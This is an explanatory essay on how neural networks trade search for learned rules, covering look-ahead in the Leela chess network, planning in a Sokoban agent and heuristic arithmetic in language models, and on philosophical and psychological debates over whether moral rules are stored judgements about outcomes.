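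Jones had expected search during play to need much less computation than training, because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them. But unlike a search, training benefits every later move rather than just one. This advantage shrinks if the rules of the game change and the network has to train again. Larger problems also require more training, and the amount needed for perfect play increased about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column.

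These figures may not apply to other games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that strength grew much more slowly with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago than in Jones's Hex data. Extra training might therefore replace less search in those games.

### Looking ahead inside a chess network

In all these comparisons, "without search" means that no program outside the network explores future moves. The network could still work out some of them within its own layers. When Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers but kept the number of parameters fixed, networks with eight or more layers solved about 80% of puzzles, while those with two and four layers solved 55% and 41%. The extra layers could have helped by carrying out further steps of calculation or by recognising more complicated patterns.

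Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked inside Leela's policy network for a more direct answer. The network keeps separate information for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could check whether it stored a future move at the square where the piece would land. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn captures it, and then checkmates by moving a rook to h4, so a player who looked only at the first exchange would see a lost knight.

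The researchers made a small change to each board, such as adding a piece, that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They ran Leela on the changed board and copied its activity at a single square into a run on the original board. Copying the activity at the landing square of White's second move (h4 in the example) had an effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. For the most influential unrelated square, the equivalent drop was from 50% to about 37%.

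They also found a connection that often carried information from the landing square of the second move back to the landing square of the first. Removing this one connection affected the network's choice of move more than removing 4,095 others in the same part of the network. They then trained a probe, a simple program that reads a network's activity, to identify White's second move. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a network with random connections.

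Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to require look-ahead, so their results do not show how often the network uses it in ordinary positions. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest. The study also followed only one line of play in each puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and that it considers several lines. How it does so varies greatly with the position.

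### When a rule overrides the calculated move

A network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) took the activity after each of Leela's layers and converted it directly into a choice of move, skipping the later layers. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the full network chose another. When they repeated Jenner's tests on 8,648 of these puzzles, the network still represented the later moves of the winning line, and these representations still affected the probability of the right first move.

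The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of these puzzles, and the network usually replaced the winning move with a quiet one. Its late layers increasingly favoured safe play. When the researchers shifted the network's activity to reduce the weight it gave to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same shift led the network to solve 519 that it had previously missed and miss 129 that it had previously solved.

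When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that normally supplies Leela's training examples, it gave the winning move an average of 93% of its simulations, so the training method did not favor this mistake. The preference for safety was probably a sensible rule for the positions Leela saw in training, which it then applied to rare positions where the rule was wrong. Taking moves from the second-to-last layer would not solve the problem, because that layer played about 600 rating points worse than the full network.

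Overtrained rats show a similar pattern. They press the lever from habit but still know what it produces. In both cases, behaviour alone would suggest that the learner could not work out the answer.

### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

Leela learned by imitating a search program, so its training may have encouraged look-ahead. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the puzzle Sokoban from rewards alone, with no built-in model or search. The player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The agent's network runs through its layers three times before each move and carries information from one move to the next.

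Bush and colleagues say an agent is planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. These routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 more passes through its layers. During training, the agent began to benefit from such pauses at about the same time as the probes became able to detect its plans.

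The researchers then changed the agent's plans in puzzles with a short and a long route by altering the network's activity to indicate that the agent would never use the short route and would start along the long one. The agent walked the long way in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they altered, compared with about 30% after random changes of similar size. When they changed the planned route of a box, the agent pushed it the long way in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% after random changes.

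Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the network's plans predict its actions about 50 steps ahead. At the start of a level, the agent sometimes walked in circles, which gave the network more time to compute. Each step lowers the score by 0.1 points, but training still encouraged the behaviour, much as the cost-benefit theory would predict for a puzzle in which mistakes can be permanent.

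In a later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explain how the network builds these plans. They found parts of the network that each represent movement in one direction. High activity at a square in the "right" part, for example, means a box there will go right. The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, one stretch at a time. Where a route meets an obstacle, negative activity spreads back along it and removes the last few steps, which lets another route take over. If two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

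When the researchers erased the information that 59 of these parts carried over from earlier steps, the share of puzzles the agent solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to 37 other parts. By strengthening the connections that extend routes, they also got a network trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 puzzle, which would not have been possible if the network had only memorised a list of moves.

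The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route connects to its target sooner, not because the agent adds up the penalties for each step, as in the Bellman equation. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The network therefore plans, but it chooses between plans with a heuristic that can favour the wrong one.

### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

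Other networks reach answers without anything resembling a general procedure. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete sums such as "226 − 68 =" in a single step. In Llama3-8B, they found that about 200 units (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to produce most correct answers. Many of these units responded to a simple pattern. One became active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and slightly raised the probability of every answer in that range. Others responded to patterns such as an even first number. Together, the units made 158 the most likely answer, though no single unit determined it.

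To test this, the researchers switched off all the units that followed one type of rule. Accuracy on sums to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and it generally fell less on other sums. In a second model, tested at several stages of training, switching off 25 relevant units per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every stage. This model had apparently relied on such rules since it first became good at arithmetic, unlike a rat that starts by planning and later forms a habit.

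Nikankin and colleagues defined the types of rule themselves, so they may have missed other regularities. The models also read a number such as 226 as one symbol, which makes it hard to add digit by digit as people do. But the result shows that when a problem has a known procedure, a network's accurate answers are not evidence that it uses that procedure.

The finding about sums doesn't contradict the Sokoban findings, since a sum involves no choice between future actions. The Sokoban network's architecture also suits its task, because its grid of activity matches the board and its repeated passes can extend a route. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a more ordinary network too, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in a general environment.

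### What an intervention has to change

Reading a future action from a network is weak evidence of planning. At the junction with two levers, a left turn always leads to pressing lever A, so a probe could predict the press from a network that had stored only "turn left". The chess study's comparison with a random network shows that training put the information there, but not that the network used it. In the later Sokoban study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the earlier probes relied partly on activity that accompanied the plan without controlling it. Using a probe to change the agent's route worked 21% of the time, compared with 53% when they directly changed the parts of the network they had identified.

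If erasing information makes the network fail, that is better evidence, because it shows that the network depends on the information. But a chess network might need the activity at h4 to recognise a familiar mating pattern, without working through the moves in order. Jenner and colleagues reduced this worry by choosing changes that had little effect on a weaker network, and by blocking information about what the piece could do after its second move. Blocking that information had a large effect in 60% of the puzzles they tested.

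In a stronger test, the experimenter replaces one piece of information with another and predicts the new action. When Beckmann and colleagues changed the taxi network's representation of its position, it produced the turn that suited the new position, but a stored policy linking positions to turns would do the same. To test for planning, the experimenter has to keep the present situation the same and change what the network predicts will happen later.

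In the Sokoban experiments, inserting a plan into the network changed the agent's route. This shows that the plan controls the agent's actions, but an agent could follow an inserted plan without being able to judge whether it was good. The evidence that the agent evaluates plans comes mainly from examples in which it abandoned a blocked route, and from the connections that spread negative activity back from obstacles.

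Researchers could test evaluation more directly by making the network represent a wall across the short route while the real board stayed the same. A planner should switch to the long route from its first step, and its predictions for the later squares should change to match. If the wall lay across the long route instead, neither its route nor its predictions should change. An agent with a stored rule might make mistakes near the imaginary wall, but its first step should stay the same.

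### Written reasoning in language models

Language models can do extra computation outside the network by writing out steps before they answer. Sandmann and colleagues compare this to a search in which the model proposes chains of reasoning. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then trains the model on the successful chains. This training resembles expert iteration, with written attempts in place of simulated games.

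Such training could teach a model to write better reasoning or to answer correctly without it. Only the second reduces the computation needed for each answer. An experimenter could test for it by forbidding written steps and comparing the model's accuracy before and after training. GPT-6 Astra scored high on ARC-AGI-3 without long written reasoning, but this result does not show whether earlier training on such reasoning made the score possible.

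The experimenter would also need to test the model on problems unlike those in training. A model that learned to answer directly might have stored the general method behind the reasoning, or many narrow rules like those Nikankin and colleagues found. Either could match the written reasoning's answers on familiar problems, just as the taxi network trained on shortest routes performed well on ordinary trips, but only the general method would be likely to keep working when the problems changed.

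The benefit of extra computation is also harder to predict for language models than in Hex. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) found no general law, because the benefit depends on the method, the problem's difficulty and the accuracy of the feedback. It cites one result in which performance rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so going from 10 attempts to 100 helps about as much as going from one to 10.

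*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) considers the computation used for training and answering together. Earlier formulas for dividing computation between a model's size and its training data either ignored the computation needed to use the model or assumed that it would answer in one pass. A smaller model uses less computation on each pass, so if a model will make many passes for each answer, it can be worth training a smaller one on more data than the earlier formulas recommend, which is what "overtraining" means here.

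A model that can answer directly or reason first also faces the problem of arbitration. It needs a way to detect, with little computation, that its direct answer is wrong. Leela has a separate output that estimates the chance of winning, which might serve this purpose. In 97% of the puzzles where the network overrode the winning move, this estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move the network played. A program could compare the network's few most likely moves in this way and start a longer search only when the estimate favors a move other than the network's first choice. The check would save computation only if this rarely happened in positions where the first choice was already right.

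## Whether moral rules are stored judgements about outcomes

Leela sometimes rejects a winning sacrifice because it is biased towards safe moves. People may do something similar when they refuse to break a promise or push someone, even when doing so would do more good. If moral rules are stored judgements about outcomes, they can go out of date or fail in unusual cases, like any other stored answer. Philosophers argued over this idea before psychologists had a theory of stored values.

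### Rules that summarise and rules that define

Much of the argument concerned utilitarianism, the doctrine that an action is right or wrong because of its consequences for everyone's welfare. *Two Concepts of Rules* (Rawls, 1955) distinguishes two ways for a utilitarian to understand a rule. On the summary view, people judge particular cases by their consequences and, because similar cases recur, save time by recording the usual verdict as a rule. For example, someone who repeatedly decides that it is best not to tell a dying patient what the illness is may adopt a rule against telling. Rawls quotes the legal philosopher John Austin, who called such rules "handy abridgments" of the reasoning behind them. Anyone may reconsider a summary rule in a particular case, and people who could calculate instantly and without error would not need such rules.

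On the practice view, rules create the actions they govern. A person can run and slide anywhere, but can steal a base only in a game of baseball. A batter who asked for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole would have misunderstood the game. Rawls argues that promising is also a practice. People could not have discovered from past cases that keeping promises usually works out well, because nobody could make a promise until people understood that promises bind. People who promise give up the freedom to decide later, on the merits, whether to do what they promised, so that others can make plans. The practice excuses breaking a promise in some cases, such as when keeping it would have extremely severe consequences, but not simply because breaking it was best on the whole.

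A utilitarian can still judge the practice itself by its consequences. Rawls imagines an institution called "telishment", in which officials may frame an innocent person to deter a wave of crime. A single case might seem beneficial, but nobody could effectively check the officials, and the public would never know whether a convict was guilty, so a utilitarian would have good reason to reject the institution.

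Rawls suspected that practices define relatively few of the actions in moral life. People could push or injure each other even if no rules existed, so a rule against doing so could be a summary of past judgements about outcomes.

### The charge of rule-worship

Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, accepts moral rules only as rules of thumb. Suppose following a rule has the best results in 99% of cases, and someone correctly works out that the present case is an exception. Smart calls it "superstitious rule-worship" to follow the rule anyway and so allow avoidable misery. He compares the rule-follower to a navigator who has an almanac that is right 99% of the time, finds the ship's true position by a longer calculation, and then uses the almanac's answer instead.

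Smart adds that the navigator might reasonably keep to the almanac if the longer calculation were prone to error. Suppose the rule is right in 99% of cases and a person's own calculation in 95%, with only two options and independent errors. Only the calculation is wrong in 4.95% of cases, and only the rule is wrong in 0.95%, so when they disagree, the rule is right 84% of the time. The person should override the rule only if the calculation is more than 99% reliable, or if something about the case makes the rule less reliable than usual.

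People often calculate under worse conditions than this. In Smart's examples, a man who sees someone drowning has no time to work out whether the person might be Hitler, and an unhappy spouse considering divorce is likely to exaggerate the unhappiness and underestimate the harm to the children. The philosopher R. M. Hare made such limits central to *Moral Thinking* (1981). He separated an intuitive level, where people follow well-chosen rules, from a critical level, where they choose those rules by their consequences and settle conflicts between them. People with little time, poor information and a bias in their own favour often do more good by keeping to the rules, so they have reason to become reluctant to break them. Bias is especially hard to correct because it can also distort people's judgement of how reliable their calculations are.

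Smart accepts that fallible people should usually trust the rules, so he and Hare disagree less than the charge of rule-worship suggests. Smart and Rawls differ more sharply over secret promises. In Smart's example, a man promises a friend dying on a desert island that he will give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. Nobody else knows of the promise, and a hospital could do more good with the money. Smart argues that the man should give the money to the hospital, though he admits that he would probably keep the promise himself. Rawls considers a similar promise from a son to his dying father. He argues that if the practice of promising allowed this exception, nobody could ask for or give such a promise. Hare's argument gives the son reasons to distrust his calculation of the outcomes, but Rawls denies that the son may use that calculation at all.

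### The switch and the footbridge

*Action, Outcome, and Value* (Cushman, 2013) and *Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) propose that aversion to harmful acts comes partly from stored values, which summarise how those acts turned out in the past, while concern for results comes from planning. Pushing people has usually led to distress and punishment, so the act acquires a negative value, which persists even when pushing would do good. A habit that depends only on repetition could not explain this aversion, because it does not reflect whether the act turned out badly.

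Both apply the theory to imaginary cases in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone intervenes. In the switch case, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, someone can push a large man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley. Most people approve of diverting the trolley, but only a small minority approve of pushing. In a third case, a switch opens a trapdoor under the man on the bridge. People judge this worse than diverting the trolley but more acceptable than pushing.

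A planner that counts only deaths treats all three cases alike, because acting saves five people and kills one. In Crockett's account, the brain adds the planned and stored values together. Cushman suggests that a stored value can also attach to a mental step, such as adopting the aim of harming someone. Pushing the man or opening the trapdoor requires aiming to put him in the trolley's path, while diverting the trolley would work even if nobody were on the side track.

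The values in this table are invented. They give the aim and the push equal weight because Cushman cites evidence that the difference between harm as a means and harm as a side effect explains about half the gap between the switch and footbridge cases.

| Action | Value from planning | Stored value of the movement | Stored value of aiming at harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley | +4 | 0 | 0 | +4 |
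| Open the trapdoor | +4 | 0 | −3 | +1 |
| Push the man | +4 | −3 | −3 | −2 |

If pushing saved ten people, planning would contribute +9 and the total would rise to +3. A sum like this can count heavily against an act but can't forbid it absolutely. Yet Cushman points out in *From moral concern to moral constraint* that people often feel morality forbids some acts absolutely. The theory therefore needs something more to explain that feeling.

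Doubt that a man's body would stop a trolley does not explain why people judge pushing him to be worse than using the trapdoor, because much the same doubt applies to both. It might also make people refuse to push, though. If the chance of success were below one in five, pushing would kill more people on average than it saved, and a planner would refuse too.

Crockett explains the difference between means and side effects without assuming a stored value for aiming at harm. She suggests that people reflexively stop following a line of thought when it reaches something unpleasant. In the switch case, they therefore ignore the one death but still count the five people saved, so diverting the trolley is worth up to +5. In the trapdoor case, the rescue depends on the death, so they count neither, and opening the trapdoor is worth as little as 0. An experimenter could test the two explanations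 with a plan that has an unpleasant step but harms nobody, such as wading through sewage to reach a brake. If Crockett is right, people will undervalue this plan too, whereas an aversion to harming people should not affect it.

Stored values might also explain why people usually think it worse to poison someone than to withhold an antidote. Cushman argues that the brain stores values mainly for actions and much less for doing nothing, so people have to think about the consequences to condemn an omission fully. In a brain-imaging study he cites, people who condemned harmful omissions more strongly showed more activity in regions involved in deliberate control. The study found no such relationship for harmful actions.

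Cushman's most distinctive prediction is that an act should seem worse if it is a more typical way of doing harm. For example, pushing someone with the hands should seem worse than pushing them equally hard with the buttocks, because people have more often seen hands used to do harm. In 2013, he listed this as a question for future research.

### Evidence from pretend harm and real shocks

In an experiment that Cushman describes, people performed harmful-looking actions that they knew were harmless, such as firing a fake gun or hammering a pipe hidden under someone's trouser leg. Their blood vessels constricted, a sign of aversion, more than when they watched the same actions or made similar movements that did not look harmful. This resembles an outcome devaluation test, because the reaction persisted without the harm that would justify it.

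Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) distinguish discomfort with an action from discomfort with its outcome. Cushman reports that participants rated how upset they would feel at, for example, stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife or seeing a footballer break a leg. Discomfort with harmful-looking actions strongly predicted disapproval of sacrificing one person to save others, even when people answered the two sets of questions two years apart. Discomfort with injuries predicted it weakly or not at all. These results link moral judgement to feelings about actions, but they do not show that people acquired those feelings through reward and punishment.

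Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, studied how 36 people learned in a version of the two-step task where their choices could lead to painful electric shocks for themselves or a stranger. The average weight on planning, *w*, was 0.55 when people chose for themselves and 0.45 when they chose for the stranger. After a shock to the stranger, people were more likely to change their first choice, whether or not that choice had led to its usual destination.

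A separate analysis of their choices found stronger signs of learning from stored values when the stranger was at risk, but no reduction in planning. Because *w* measures only the balance between the two, a lower *w* can reflect more influence from stored values rather than less planning. People also responded equally fast for themselves and for the stranger, so their response times give no sign that they were less attentive when the stranger was at risk.

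Rewards produced a different pattern. In *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality* (Huang, Du and Zhen, 2026), 92 adults did a version of the redesigned spaceship task, earning points for themselves or for an anonymous future participant. They planned less for the other person and earned that person fewer points (an average of 624, against 662 for themselves). Stored values also had less influence on their choices for the other person. The drop in planning was smaller among people who generally gave more weight to others' interests.

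People may therefore save effort when a stranger's reward is at stake but rely more on stored values when they could hurt the stranger. However, the two studies used different tasks. Huang and colleagues also cite a third study, by Navidi and others, that found no difference in planning when the recipient was present and judging the participant's performance. To test whether harm explains the different results, an experimenter would need to use shocks and rewards in the same task.

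People in these tasks learn which picture to choose, which is quite different from learning a moral rule. Maier, Cheung and Lieder studied moral learning more directly. They gave people a series of dilemmas in which following a moral rule conflicted with weighing harms against benefits, and showed them the consequences of each choice. People came to rely more on whichever approach had produced better results. Like the students who learned how much to plan from how often the screen changed, they seem to have learned when a general way of deciding works, as well as which actions are good.

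### Learning about acts nobody has tried

Few people have been punished for pushing someone off a bridge, so any stored value for that act must come from other experience. Cushman suggests that people generalise from pushing others in childhood, and that they learn about acts such as shooting from films and from what others tell them. Crockett adds that planning can train stored values through imagined actions, as in the Dyna algorithm.

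These replies are plausible, but they make the theory harder to test. A stored value depends on the situation as well as the movement, so hammering a nail has a different value from hammering a shin. The theory therefore has to explain why the brain treats the footbridge like a playground, where pushing usually does harm, instead of as a new situation in which pushing saves lives. Imagined practice should also be able to weaken the aversion to pushing. If people repeatedly imagined cases in which pushing someone saved five others and their aversion did not weaken, that would count against this part of the theory.

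People also learn many moral rules in words and apply them deliberately. Someone can refuse pork after hearing a rule once, without ever having eaten pork or suffered for doing so. Cushman acknowledges this difficulty and suggests that the rule may gradually become an automatic aversion, or that the brain may store a value for the mental act of applying the rule. The second suggestion would let a stored value play a part in almost any deliberate rule-following, so it needs independent evidence that such a value exists.

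In *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, Ayars (2016) says the theory explains only some non-utilitarian judgements. Cushman himself excludes much of the aversion to sibling incest, which seems to depend on an evolved way of recognising kin. A learned aversion is also not enough to make an act seem wrong, since people learn to avoid hot stoves without thinking it immoral to touch one.

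### Explaining a rule and justifying it

Even if stored values fully explained why people refuse to push the man, that would not show whether they are right to refuse. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong in themselves, whatever good they would do. Sunstein's *Is Deontology a Heuristic?* gives the example that slavery is wrong whatever the result of a utilitarian calculation. A person may have learned this through praise and punishment, but that does not make it false, since people learn arithmetic the same way.

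Cushman argues that the theory can help justify rules, because a stored value compresses much experience into a simple policy that tends to work well. He compares this to rule utilitarianism, which recommends simple rules that tend to maximise welfare. But the learner's rewards may not match everyone's welfare. A child whose parents punish embarrassing truths may come to dislike honesty, however much good it does others. Rawls's summary rules record judgements about what was best for everyone, whereas a stored value may record only what was pleasant or painful for the learner.

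Greene (2017) uses the contrast between planning and stored values to assess the strengths and weaknesses of intuitive judgement. He is less optimistic about intuitions than the philosopher Peter Railton, to whom he is replying, but describes their disagreement as one of emphasis. In the footbridge case, someone who judges rules by their outcomes has little reason to trust an aversion learned from ordinary pushing, because the example stipulates that this push will save five lives. A real bystander would not have that guarantee, and Crockett suggests that rules are useful when outcomes are uncertain.

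Planning does not justify a moral judgement either. Cushman notes that a planner could care more about its reputation, the law or people nearby than about the number of lives saved. Such a planner might calculate the outcomes accurately and still leave the switch alone.
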